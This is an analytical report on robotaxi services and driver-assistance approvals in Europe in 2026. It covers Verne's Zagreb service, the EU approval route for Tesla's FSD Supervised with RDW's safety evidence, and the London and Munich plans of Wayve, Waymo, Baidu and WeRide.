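Moscow is a stronger counterexample to Verne's claim. In 2023 the Russian company Yandex began offering robotaxi rides in the city's Yasenevo district. Selected users booked in an app and paid 100 roubles (a little over €1 at the time), and an employee rode in the car. Verne offered a very similar service in Zagreb three years later. Moscow is in Europe, so Verne's claim is wrong if "Europe" means the continent. The claim seems to be right for the EU, which may be what Verne's customers and investors had in mind.

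The claim about driverless operation is weaker. According to Matanović, the companies said their September test was the first of its kind on public roads in Europe. In 2018 Yandex had already carried passengers in the Russian town of Innopolis with nobody in the driver's seat, though an engineer sat beside it. In 2021 the French company EasyMile received permission to run a small shuttle with no staff on board, on a public road at a medical campus in Toulouse. WeRide received permits for driverless vehicles in France and Switzerland in 2025.

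Verne and Pony.ai can still defend a narrower claim, that theirs was the first robotaxi test of its kind in Europe. They used an ordinary car at normal road speeds, whereas EasyMile's shuttle was slow and had a short route. The car also carried invited passengers from outside the company and, according to Avto-magazin, no employee. Whether the claim holds depends mainly on how far WeRide had used its permits by then.

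In December, Zagreb still had no driverless ride that anyone could book and pay for, which would be the more valuable first. Verne planned to offer one in 2027.

### More than 2,000 cars

Uber and Pony.ai later agreed on a European fleet of more than 2,000 robotaxis. Zagreb's planned 30 cars would make up about 1.5% of it.

The companies have said little about where they will expand next. According to ICTbusiness, Verne was considering more than 30 cities in April, besides the 11 with which it was discussing permits. In August the three partners said they would name the next European cities later in the year. Verne told Hina in October that tests had already begun in some cities, but Hina's report does not name them.

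At 14 rides per car, 2,000 cars would provide 28,000 rides a day. The Zagreb service took six months to provide 5,000. Uber has enough customers to make 28,000 rides a day conceivable, and Pony.ai already runs a 2,000-car fleet, mostly in China, but neither company has yet shown that it can find enough riders for even ten cars in a European city.

Someone would also have to pay for the cars, and at the €60,000 per robotaxi assumed earlier, 2,000 would cost €120 million. That is most of what Verne had raised from private investors, and it excludes depots and staff. Pejković told Mrazović that Uber, Kia and the Saudi investment fund were ready to put in more money. He named Uber among the existing investors, so Uber seems to have made the investment that it still only intended to make in March.

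The agreement is probably not a firm order, since the European cars are presumably among the more than 4,000 robotaxis for which Pony.ai was still negotiating contracts. The companies can also deploy the cars only as fast as they obtain permits. Croatia had changed two laws to make driverless services possible, but two years later Verne was still waiting for the city's decision.

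## Tesla's supervised driving system in the Netherlands and the EU

On 10 April 2026, two days after Verne opened its Zagreb service, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved FSD Supervised, which Tesla then sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Some reports still treated the approval as part of the robotaxi race. The Next Web (2026), for example, grouped it with the British developer Wayve's planned robotaxi trials in London and tests of Volkswagen's vans in Los Angeles.

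The confusion comes partly from the old name, but more from Tesla's share price. Much of the company's value of about $1 trillion depends on chief executive Elon Musk's bet that self-driving software and robotaxis will bring in a lot of revenue, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). Investors therefore tend to see any approval of the software as a step towards driverless taxis.

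In April, an Arcfox in Zagreb and a Tesla in Amsterdam could both drive through city traffic while a person at the wheel watched, so both were at Level 2 by Smith's functional measure. Tesla's European approval requires the driver to stay at the wheel, but Pony.ai had designed its system to work without one, and in September it carried passengers with the driver's seat empty.

### What the car does and what the driver must do

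FSD Supervised follows a satnav route, changes lanes and parks, according to *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech*. It works on motorways and in cities. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes a camera-based system that does not need to identify lane markings. The system is "end-to-end", meaning that one piece of trained software does the work that other cars divide among separate functions, such as lane keeping and distance control.

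Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep them free to take it back at once. Sensors check this and whether the driver's eyes are on the road. A driver who looks away gets a series of warnings and has to show that they are paying attention again. If they repeatedly fail to do so, they temporarily cannot switch the system on. RDW gives reading a newspaper as an example of what the monitoring prevents.

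Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, called active monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". According to Tesla's manual, the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes, so the driver has to be ready to correct it before any warning sounds.

That is a hard job to do well, because drivers get less practice at catching mistakes as the system improves. Cameras can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, worries in *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* that drivers will come to rely on the system too much.

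Traficom also notes that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first reach for it, possibly while the system is turning it, and that some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. If reaching takes one second, a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres before the driver begins to steer.

### From a Dutch approval to an EU rule

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the requirements for Level 2 systems of this kind, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Carmakers could already sell systems that steer while the driver holds the wheel, and some that let drivers take their hands off it on motorways. BMW and Ford have approvals for hands-off systems.

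FSD Supervised goes further because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities and on country roads too. According to Traficom, it also departs from the rules by matching the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot determine the speed limit with certainty. Tesla needed several smaller exemptions because the rules are written for separate functions rather than one system that performs them all.

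Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, sets out a four-step route to approval for new technology that does not fit the existing rules.

1. The maker shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe and as clean as the rules require.
2. The authority grants a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may accept that approval for their own roads, or wait.
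4. The member states vote in the TCMV, the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, on extending it to the whole EU.

Approval needs the votes of 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A state that abstains does not count towards either figure. If the committee approves, Traficom expects the approval to apply across the EU about three weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, so a country that has accepted the system can lose it because of other countries' votes.

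Approval would also affect other carmakers, because Article 40 of the same law would oblige the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which every carmaker could use the same exemption. Mercedes, for example, might then be able to offer its own city assistance system hands-free.

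ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argues that the vote therefore "effectively becomes a major policy decision", although the committee meets behind closed doors and outsiders have no formal chance to ask questions or comment. This complaint is fair whether or not the system is safe, because the committee is deciding whether drivers in European cities may take their hands off the wheel through a procedure better suited to approving a new kind of headlamp.

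### What RDW tested

RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from June, lists more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also mentions data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system.

Nearly all of those kilometres must have come from Tesla's test cars. RDW's explanation can be read as if they were part of the 3,000 hours, but the cars would then have had to average 600 km/h. RDW says that it checked how Tesla had collected the data and whether the data was complete and accurate, and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW did extensive testing of its own, but the statistical part of the case depends on data that Tesla supplied.

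RDW sensibly compared the test cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have FSD Supervised. Comparing them with the average car would have made the system look better than it is, because the average car is older and has fewer safety features. One weakness is that Tesla's own staff drove the test cars in Finland, and probably in other countries too. They are likely to supervise the system better than customers would, because it is their job.

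RDW also changed its conclusion from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe as" them in June. It cited strict driver monitoring both times and does not appear to have explained the change. The June wording is close to the equivalent safety that Article 39 requires. In April, RDW had claimed more than the law required and more than any published figure supported.

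Neither version compares the system with an attentive person driving without it. That is the comparison most owners would care about.

### What 24 million kilometres can prove

RDW reported that by mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car in just under ten weeks, or 9 km a day. Dutch cars average roughly 30 km a day, so the 24 million probably counts only kilometres driven with the system switched on.

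Twenty-four million kilometres sounds like a great deal, but fatal crashes are rare. Around 700 people a year die on Dutch roads, where motor vehicles drive something like 140 billion kilometres. This gives about five deaths per billion kilometres. Over 24 million kilometres, the expected number of deaths at that rate is

0.024 billion km × 5 deaths per billion km = 0.12 deaths.

If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−0.12), or about 89%. Ordinary Dutch traffic would most likely have had no deaths either. The table shows the same calculation for systems more dangerous than average.

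| Death rate compared with the Dutch average | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.12 | 89% |
| 5 times as high | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10 times as high | 1.2 | 30% |
| 25 times as high | 3.0 | 5% |

The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate at least 25 times that of average traffic. The cars would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death to show, with the same confidence, that their death rate was no higher than average. At the pace they set in spring, they would have driven about 85 million kilometres by early December.

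The national rate is only a rough comparison. It includes cyclists who died in falls with no car involved, and it covers all roads, whereas Tesla owners may use the system mostly on motorways, where there are fewer deaths per kilometre. Both points suggest that the expected number of deaths is below 0.12, which makes the clean record even less informative. That record also comes from the system and its driver together, so it is little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

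Less serious crashes happen much more often and could provide useful evidence sooner. But RDW did not define a "relevant" incident, and its June explanation does not say how many minor crashes occurred or how often drivers had to take over. RDW receives better information than it publishes, because it made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported RDW's next update, in which the regulator said there had been no relevant incidents requiring its intervention since April. This is a narrower statement than the one in June, because an incident could be serious without requiring RDW to intervene. RDW also gave no distance this time.

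### Ice, bends and a 50% speed margin

Officials in other countries questioned the system's name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads, EVMagz reported. Traficom's June review is the most detailed public account of these concerns. It is also the most useful, because Traficom's overall view of the system was positive. Traficom said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver, could react faster and had coped with difficult weather in other markets.

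One of its doubts concerned sudden events, such as a car losing its grip on ice at high speed, when the driver has the least time to take the wheel. Another concerned overtaking. Tesla states in its manual that the system does not work optimally on roads with sharp bends, yet has programmed it to overtake there too. Many Finnish main roads have one lane in each direction, limits of 60 to 100 km/h, and bends and hills that hide oncoming traffic from cameras as well as drivers.

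The speed setting caused the most trouble. Drivers could allow the car to go up to 50% above the limit it had detected, so it could reach 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the braking distance at 75 km/h is 2.25 times that at 50 km/h. The setting was a maximum, and the car still adapted its speed to the situation. On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h.

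According to Traficom, Tesla gave two reasons for the margin: the system sometimes misreads the speed limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. The first is a real problem, but an attentive driver can solve it by briefly pressing the accelerator. The second amounts to a request to break the law because other drivers do. Juhola pointed out that speeding is very common in Finland, so people would probably use the setting to speed.

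Sweden and Norway had raised the same concern, according to EVwire's *Finland may approve Tesla FSD Supervised before EU vote*. ETSC reported that by the end of June Sweden had indicated it might oppose EU approval because of this concern. Norway is not in the EU and has no vote.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety data

ETSC wrote to nearly every EU transport minister on 12 June, arguing that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that the system contributes to road safety. ETSC said independent research had found that this kind of assisted driving offers no benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology already required in the EU. It also asked why governments should adopt a system that American federal authorities were investigating, in one case because it had run red lights.

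RDW had already said in April that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. This weakens the argument based on the American investigations, though they are still a reason to ask whether the European version makes the same mistakes. It also weakens Tesla's case, because good American crash statistics would then prove little about Europe.

Those statistics drew news coverage three days after ETSC's letter. Tesla had given RDW its self-published safety figures during the approval process, and independent researchers told Reuters that the figures amounted to misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent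 Karremans, and then RDW denied that Tesla had misled the authority.

Tesla's published figures may well be misleading, but RDW may not have relied on them. It says it used European data, a different comparison and its own tests. Nobody outside can check this. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it during an approval.

ETSC asked other states to wait for an open debate and for safety evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). RDW could meet part of this request fairly easily by publishing a monthly count of kilometres, crashes and takeovers. This would reveal few trade secrets, and Waymo's crash reports in the United States show that outsiders can do useful work with such numbers.

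### The new name and the 10% limit

Tesla needed votes from governments that had doubts. In the autumn, Germany said it would support EU approval if Tesla changed the system's name and cut the speed margin to 10%, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026) reported that by 7 October Tesla had offered to rename the system and Germany's transport minister was backing quick approval. Three days later, the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" was already on the company's European websites, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026).

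On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved the changes for the cars themselves. The new name appears on the screen and in the manual. The speed margin fell from 50% to 10%, so a driver can now let the car go no faster than 55 km/h on a 50 km/h street. The margin returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default. Jakobi adds that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h and that the attention warnings now come earlier.

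According to NodoZone, RDW said that Tesla changed the name on its own initiative, not because RDW intervened. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, attributes the changes to pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Both accounts can be true because RDW had approved the system with the old name and the 50% margin, while the other governments wanted something stricter. The need for a majority led to a more cautious system than the original safety assessment had.

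The changes dealt with the name and most of the speeding, but did much less about ice, overtaking on winding roads or the time drivers need to reach for the wheel. Finland nevertheless accepted the approval on 10 November. Traficom argued that drivers could now get to know the system before the hardest part of winter, and warned that snow, slush, dirt and complex traffic can interfere with it. It also reminded drivers that they have to pay any speeding fines themselves.

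### Twelve countries and a vote on 15 December

By early December, the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries allowed the system.

| When | Countries |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Netherlands |
| By 12 June | Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium, Denmark |
| September | Slovenia |
| By early November | Croatia, Latvia and, it appears, Czechia and Slovakia |
| November | Finland, Italy |

The entries for Czechia and Slovakia are the least certain and come from an online tracker that Jakobi cites. Greece announced a bill in May but does not appear to have accepted the approval yet.

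Most of the safety evidence behind the twelve approvals came from one authority, the Dutch RDW. Slovenia, for instance, recognised the Dutch approval and did not test the system itself, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. Finland spent months questioning Tesla and RDW, but if RDW missed something, Finland and the other countries could easily have missed it too.

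The committee discussed the application on 30 June without a vote. Loupia (2026) reported in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* that the committee had scheduled just 25 minutes for "further discussion" at its 6 October meeting, and again no vote. The next meeting was first due on 1 December, then moved to 7 December and finally to 15 December. Faisal (2026) notes in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda is the first to mention a vote, but only a "possible" one.

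The committee could therefore postpone the decision again. The Commission was preparing a draft decision, but according to Jakobi it had also written that everyone involved thought further technical changes were needed to settle safety concerns. The Netherlands had sent a revised list of changes on 10 November.

Transport minister Philippe Tabarot announced on 4 December that France will vote for the system, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* (Loupia, 2026). This removed the largest political obstacle. France had refused the system in July and said in September that it would run its own tests. Tabarot's ministry asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond quickly to problems that French drivers report.

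Even with France, the numbers are tight.

| | Member states | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve that allow the system | 12 | 28.7% |
| Germany | 1 | About 18.5% |
| France | 1 | About 15% |
| Together | 14 | About 62% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Spain or Poland alone would close the gap, but Tesla would probably need two smaller countries, such as Sweden and Portugal. This assumes that all twelve countries vote yes, which is likely but not certain. Traficom has said that accepting the approval does not commit Finland to supporting it in the committee, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*.

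Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval that month. Support from Germany and France gave him better grounds than before, but Tesla's forecasts deserve some caution. The company had named expected dates more than once before the Dutch approval, and RDW had, unusually, commented publicly on the application while it was still open.

### What a yes vote would mean for a Tesla robotaxi

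An EU approval would let Tesla sell or activate its Level 2 system in cars with its latest hardware in all 27 EU countries. It would not permit driverless rides, which would require the same three permissions that Verne needs, starting with approval of a Level 4 vehicle.

Little of the safety case for FSD Supervised would apply to a robotaxi. RDW's main argument for the system is that the car monitors its driver closely, and a robotaxi has no driver to monitor. Tesla would instead have to show that the car can handle its own mistakes and failures, for example when low sun blinds a camera. The Zagreb cars can fall back on lidar and radar then. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, could not use the Level 2 approval.

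A taxi driver could presumably use the system with a passenger in the back, much as Tesla's Bay Area drivers do. The company would still be paying a driver for every car, so this would be an ordinary taxi service with a good driver-assistance system.

The benefits for a later robotaxi are indirect. Tesla would earn money from the software in Europe and learn how European authorities assess it. It could also gather far more driving experience than any robotaxi company in Europe. Dutch owners drove 24 million km in under ten weeks, while Verne's passengers in Zagreb had covered perhaps 50,000 km in six months. Like Momenta, Tesla could use recordings from private cars to improve its software, if EU data protection law allows it.

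The two kinds of approval differ most in how many cars they allow. Nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had the Level 2 system by June, and no EU rule limits how many more can get it. A Tesla robotaxi would fall under the limit of 1,500 registrations a year, so Tesla's large factories would be of little use for robotaxis in the EU until the Commission lifted that limit. Tesla does not appear to have announced an application for a driverless service in any EU country.

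## Waymo, Wayve, Baidu and WeRide in Europe

In March 2026, as Verne prepared to open in Zagreb, Waymo, the British company Wayve and China's Baidu had plans for London but no passengers there. WeRide, another Chinese developer, was working with public transport companies in smaller places on the continent.

| | March 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve in London | Testing, with a launch on Uber planned | Paid rides since 3 September, with a driver in every car |
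| Waymo in London | Mapping, with people driving the cars | Self-driving tests with a specialist at the wheel, no passengers |
| Waymo in Munich | Nothing announced | Preparing, with public rides planned for late 2027 |
| Baidu in London | Planned with Lyft and Uber | Tests with safety operators since July, public rides planned for 2027 |

### Twelve cars among 45,000 drivers

Uber and Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026. It launched with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's taxis, had approved up to 15 cars for one year.

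The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Anyone who orders an UberX, Electric or Comfort ride may get one at the usual price, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. The Mustangs go anywhere in London except the airports (Wayve, 2026). Uber had used a similar mixed service in Zagreb two weeks earlier.

Before the launch, more than 140,000 Londoners had chosen a setting in Uber's app that improves their chances of getting a Wayve car. If all 15 permitted cars gave 20 rides a day for a whole year, they would provide 109,500 rides, which is less than one for each of those people.

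Every car has a driver because of the licence that Uber and Wayve chose. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for minicabs and ordinary Uber cars. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, stay ready to take over and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even if Wayve's software runs a red light.

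By Smith's functional measure, the London cars run at Level 2, as the Zagreb cars did when that service opened. During a demonstration for AFP on 1 September, the operator briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. A good operator steps in early, so the car might not have hit anything without the takeover. How often operators take over would help show how close Wayve is to removing the driver, but the company does not appear to have published that figure.

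At the launch, neither company gave a date for driverless rides. In the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, said the approval process was "still playing out".

In a June YouGov survey of 1,053 adults, more Londoners opposed self-driving passenger vehicles (42%) than supported them (29%). Their most common worry was how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations.

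### Learning to drive without a detailed map

Waymo and Pony.ai survey a city's streets before they operate there. Since its founding in 2017, Wayve has tried to build a system that does not need such a survey. The company says its software learns general driving behaviour, so engineers do not have to write separate rules for every road and situation.

Training starts with recordings of people driving. Each recording contains what the sensors saw, the route the driver was following, and what the driver did with the steering and speed. A neural network looks at the same images and route and proposes its own action. In simplified form, training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

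(*proposed action* − *driver's action*)²

over a very large number of recorded moments. Nobody has to tell the network what a roundabout is. If the recordings contain enough roundabouts, slowing down and giving way at them is simply what reduces the error.

A network trained only to copy human drivers can compound its own mistakes. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand slightly wrong. In a fifteen-minute ride, it will make 9,000 decisions and get about nine wrong. Each error puts the car a little outside the situations in the recordings, where human drivers rarely drifted towards the kerb, and makes the next error more likely. The network therefore also has to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

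Simulation is the obvious place for that. Wayve's GAIA model generates realistic driving video from a written description. Engineers could use it to generate a scene of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus in fog, instead of waiting for one on the road. As with Pony.ai's simulator, this helps only to the extent that the simulated street behaves like a real one.

Wayve, Waymo and Pony.ai all use neural networks and simulation. Waymo, for example, trained its system in a simulated London, using what its drivers had recorded there. The companies differ mainly in how much information the car has about a particular street before it arrives.

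A stored map helps when the street layout is hard to see. If wet leaves cover a stop line, a mapped car can still locate it, while Wayve's system has to infer its position from the junction and the other traffic. A map is a disadvantage when workers move a lane overnight, because the car has to detect that the map is out of date and decide whether to follow it or the cones. Wayve's system has no stored lane that could conflict with the cones.

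A map also helps examiners check why a car stopped, because they can find the line, the rule and the detected pedestrian in separate parts of the system. In a system that learns the whole driving task, the reason is spread across the network. Wayve has a second model, LINGO, that uses ordinary language to train and explain its driving models. This may help engineers find faults, but LINGO's explanations could be plausible without giving the real cause of what the car did.

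Wayve's method should make it cheaper to enter a new city, and its London service offers some support for this. The service opened with twelve cars across almost all of Greater London, about 1,570 square kilometres, which is more than seventeen times the Zagreb service area. Wayve and Uber want to open next in Tokyo and eventually in 12 markets. But every London car has a driver to take over when the system cannot cope, so the large service area is better evidence that the system can work in many places than that it works reliably. Waymo's map-based cars have driven more than 200 million miles (320 million km), most of them with nobody at the wheel. Wayve has no comparable driverless record, partly because of British restrictions on testing. Fortune (2025) reported in October that even British developers had not been allowed to test in Britain without a safety driver or remote supervision.

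### Waymo's missed dates in London

Waymo (2025) said in October 2025 that it intended to offer Londoners rides in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel". It would run the service through its own app, and a company called Moove would look after the fleet.

People began driving Waymo's cars around London that December to map the city. About 24 cars were on the streets by late January, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). Waymo was still only mapping London when the Zagreb plan appeared in March. On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that the cars had started driving themselves, with trained specialists at the wheel.

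Waymo gave different dates for opening its London service to passengers. At an event on 28 January, it spoke of a pilot in April and a public service from as soon as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Ben Loewenstein, its head of policy for Britain and Europe, gave the fourth quarter in The Independent's *Waymo reveals date for London driverless taxi launch*. The test that began in April carried no passengers, and no public service opened in September. In late November Waymo was still not offering commercial rides and promised only to open "as soon as we can".

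Waymo tests its cars day and night in 19 London boroughs and the City of London. The cars are Jaguars built for the American service, so the steering wheel is on the left. This doesn't affect the software, but the specialists supervising the cars have to sit on the kerb side, where they see less of the oncoming traffic when a parked lorry blocks the lane.

Waymo has also been trying to build support in the city. It set up a network of ten organisations, including the Royal National Institute of Blind People, to advise on accessibility. It points out that around 60% of British guide dog owners report being refused by ride-hailing drivers, which could not happen in a driverless car. This argument is likely to help Waymo somewhat under the British Act, which takes disabled passengers into account.

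Waymo also tells London that central control of a fleet can mean "fewer empty miles" than traditional providers drive, but this argument is weaker. Its own cars drove nearly half their miles in California empty in the third quarter. Ordinary ride-hailing drivers also spend much of their time without a passenger, but Waymo's figure would not reassure a city worried about congestion.

### A permit that nobody had

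Waymo cannot rely on a private hire licence, as Wayve does, because that licence requires a driver. Waymo instead needs a permit for automated passenger services, introduced by Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The rules for these permits took effect on 15 May 2026.

The process has three parts. The Vehicle Certification Agency must first list the vehicle. The operator then applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency for the permit. For a taxi-like service in London, TfL must consent before the agency can issue the permit. No operator had completed the first part by early November, according to *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026), a summary and forecast by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

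People disagree about whose fault this is. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL had held companies up by refusing to produce the guidelines they needed. Kersley, who spoke to current and former TfL insiders, companies and researchers, points to infighting at TfL, but also to the limits of the technology and a power struggle involving the Green Party at City Hall.

TfL has a reasonable defence. On 21 October it reported that no vehicle had been listed and that it had received no request for consent, so it had nothing to refuse. The government also clarified that month that permits could go ahead without TfL's guidance. TfL's silence may still have discouraged a company from applying before it knew what TfL would demand, but that would not amount to a veto.

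The companies faced growing political resistance in London. On 1 October the London Assembly urged TfL to withhold consent unless operators met strict criteria, and a month later the mayor, Sadiq Khan, asked for powers to cap the number of robotaxis. Zagreb's draft rule had no such cap. On 25 November a transport minister told Parliament that the authorities would not simply accept companies' assurances about safety, given how complex London's roads are.

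FutureSearch thinks Waymo will most likely start paid driverless rides in London in early 2028. It assumes Waymo will get its listing and permit in the first three quarters of 2027, then spend months on free or employee-only rides, as it usually does in a new city. This is one forecaster's guess, and a quick permit could bring the date forward considerably. But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, Waymo would have to skip most of its usual steps to open before the year ends.

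### What Waymo promised Munich

On 25 August 2026, Waymo announced that it aimed to open its robotaxi service in Munich to the public "towards the end of 2027". People would start driving its cars in the coming weeks to map the streets, and trained specialists would then sit at the wheel while the cars drove themselves. The next day, Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) made it sound as if Munich was about to get robotaxis before any other EU city, which overstated Waymo's announcement.

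By the time Waymo had a plan and a target date for Munich, passengers had been paying for robotaxi rides in Zagreb for more than four months, so Waymo's rides cannot be the EU's first. They could be the first driverless rides in the EU that anyone can book, but Verne also wants to offer those in 2027. In Munich, Waymo will come after Momenta and Uber.

Waymo named 17 of the city's 25 districts for its test drives and said it would test day and night under the guidelines of Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA. It has not said how many cars it will use.

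Waymo's timetable for Munich is more cautious than the one for London. It began manual driving in London in December 2025 and hoped to carry public passengers nine to twelve months later. In Munich it has allowed about fifteen months. If the early stages take as long as they did in London, the cars would start driving themselves around the turn of the year, leaving Waymo most of 2027 to collect evidence and obtain permits.

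German politicians welcomed the news with reservations. Christian Hirte, a state secretary in the federal transport ministry, took it as proof that Germany offers legal certainty, but added that Europeans should develop and operate such technology themselves, not merely use it. An American supplier would remove the concern for cities that worry about Chinese software, but Europe would still depend on a foreign developer.

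Waymo may soon add other European cities to its plans for Munich. It set up subsidiaries in several European countries in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, and has since announced that it is preparing for a service in the Madrid region.

### Baidu on two rival apps

Baidu reached Europe through two rival American ride-hailing companies, Lyft and Uber. In August 2025 it agreed to bring its Apollo Go cars to Germany and Britain from 2026 with Lyft, which had just bought the European taxi app Freenow. Thousands of cars were to follow. That December both Lyft and Uber announced London trials with Baidu.

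The trials began on 28 July 2026 in Brent, a borough with both urban and suburban roads (Salisbury, *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing*, 2026). Baidu uses its RT6, a purpose-built electric car, with safety operators on board and no passengers. Uber confirmed that Apollo Go cars were on London's roads too (TechNode, *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time*, 2026). Freenow plans to open its service to the public in 2027, subject to approval, which is a year later than Baidu and Lyft had proposed in 2025.

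Uber and Freenow could eventually offer rides in the same kind of car. Baidu has little reason to work with only one of the apps, and Uber can likewise benefit from working with both Baidu and Wayve. Freenow is in the most delicate position because its customers include the black cab drivers whose work the cars might take. Its chief executive, Thomas Zimmermann, says the cars will support professional drivers. Freenow will offer them alongside black cabs and minicabs, and Uber describes its plans in Zagreb in a similar way.

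Baidu's cars already drive on the left in Hong Kong, which gives the company an advantage over Waymo in London. But British examiners will presumably want an explanation of the Wuhan stoppage before they let the cars run without operators.

Its Swiss project covers an area of mostly small towns and villages, where full-sized buses often run with few passengers. PostBus, the bus company owned by Swiss Post, plans to use up to 25 RT6 cars there, in the eastern cantons of St Gallen, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. Passengers would book shared rides through a service called AmiGo. PostBus planned to start testing in December 2025 and to open the service to the public by the first quarter of 2027.

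Germany was supposed to be one of the first countries under Baidu's agreement with Lyft, but Baidu does not appear to have opened a service there by early December 2026.

### WeRide's shuttles and Swiss permit

WeRide has gone furthest in Europe without staff on board, though mostly in small vehicles on short routes. In 2025 it introduced a driverless shuttle bus with Renault and the French operator beti at Rovaltain, a business park beside the high-speed railway station near Valence. The French authorities allowed the shuttle to run on public roads with no staff on board, monitored from a control centre. This was easier than Verne's 22 km airport route, because a shuttle repeating the same few kilometres encounters far fewer unexpected situations than a taxi. But WeRide and its partners removed the onboard operator more than a year before Verne planned to offer driverless rides to the public.

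WeRide's Swiss work is closer to a robotaxi service. In the Furttal, a valley north-west of Zurich, WeRide supplies the driving system for converted Nissan cars in a project with the Swiss railways and the cantons of Zurich and Aargau. The cars are meant to take people to and from the railway. Switzerland issued a permit for driverless operation in November 2025, and the partners planned to carry passengers from the first half of 2026. The permit is not evidence that the public has ridden without an operator. WeRide has also tested a shuttle for employees at Zurich airport.

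In Belgium, the Flemish transport company De Lijn began testing a WeRide shuttle in Leuven in late 2025 with an operator on board. WeRide also has a project in Denmark.

A much smaller company, the Berlin start-up Bliq, has obtained a permit in Finland, which is not valid in its home city.

### London and Zagreb compared

By early December, Wayve was ahead of Verne on more of the five questions than its twelve cars might suggest.

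| | Zagreb (Verne) | London (Wayve) | London (Waymo) | London (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do riders pay? | Yes, €1.99 | Yes, the normal Uber fare | No riders | No riders |
| Can anyone book? | Through a waiting list, or by chance on Uber | By chance on Uber | No | No |
| Is someone in the driving seat? | Yes, except on invited test rides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How large is the service area? | About 90 km² | About 1,570 km², without airports | None yet; tests in 19 boroughs and the City | None yet; tests in Brent |
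| How many cars run? | Ten in the spring | 12 at launch, 15 allowed | About 24 in January | No published figure |

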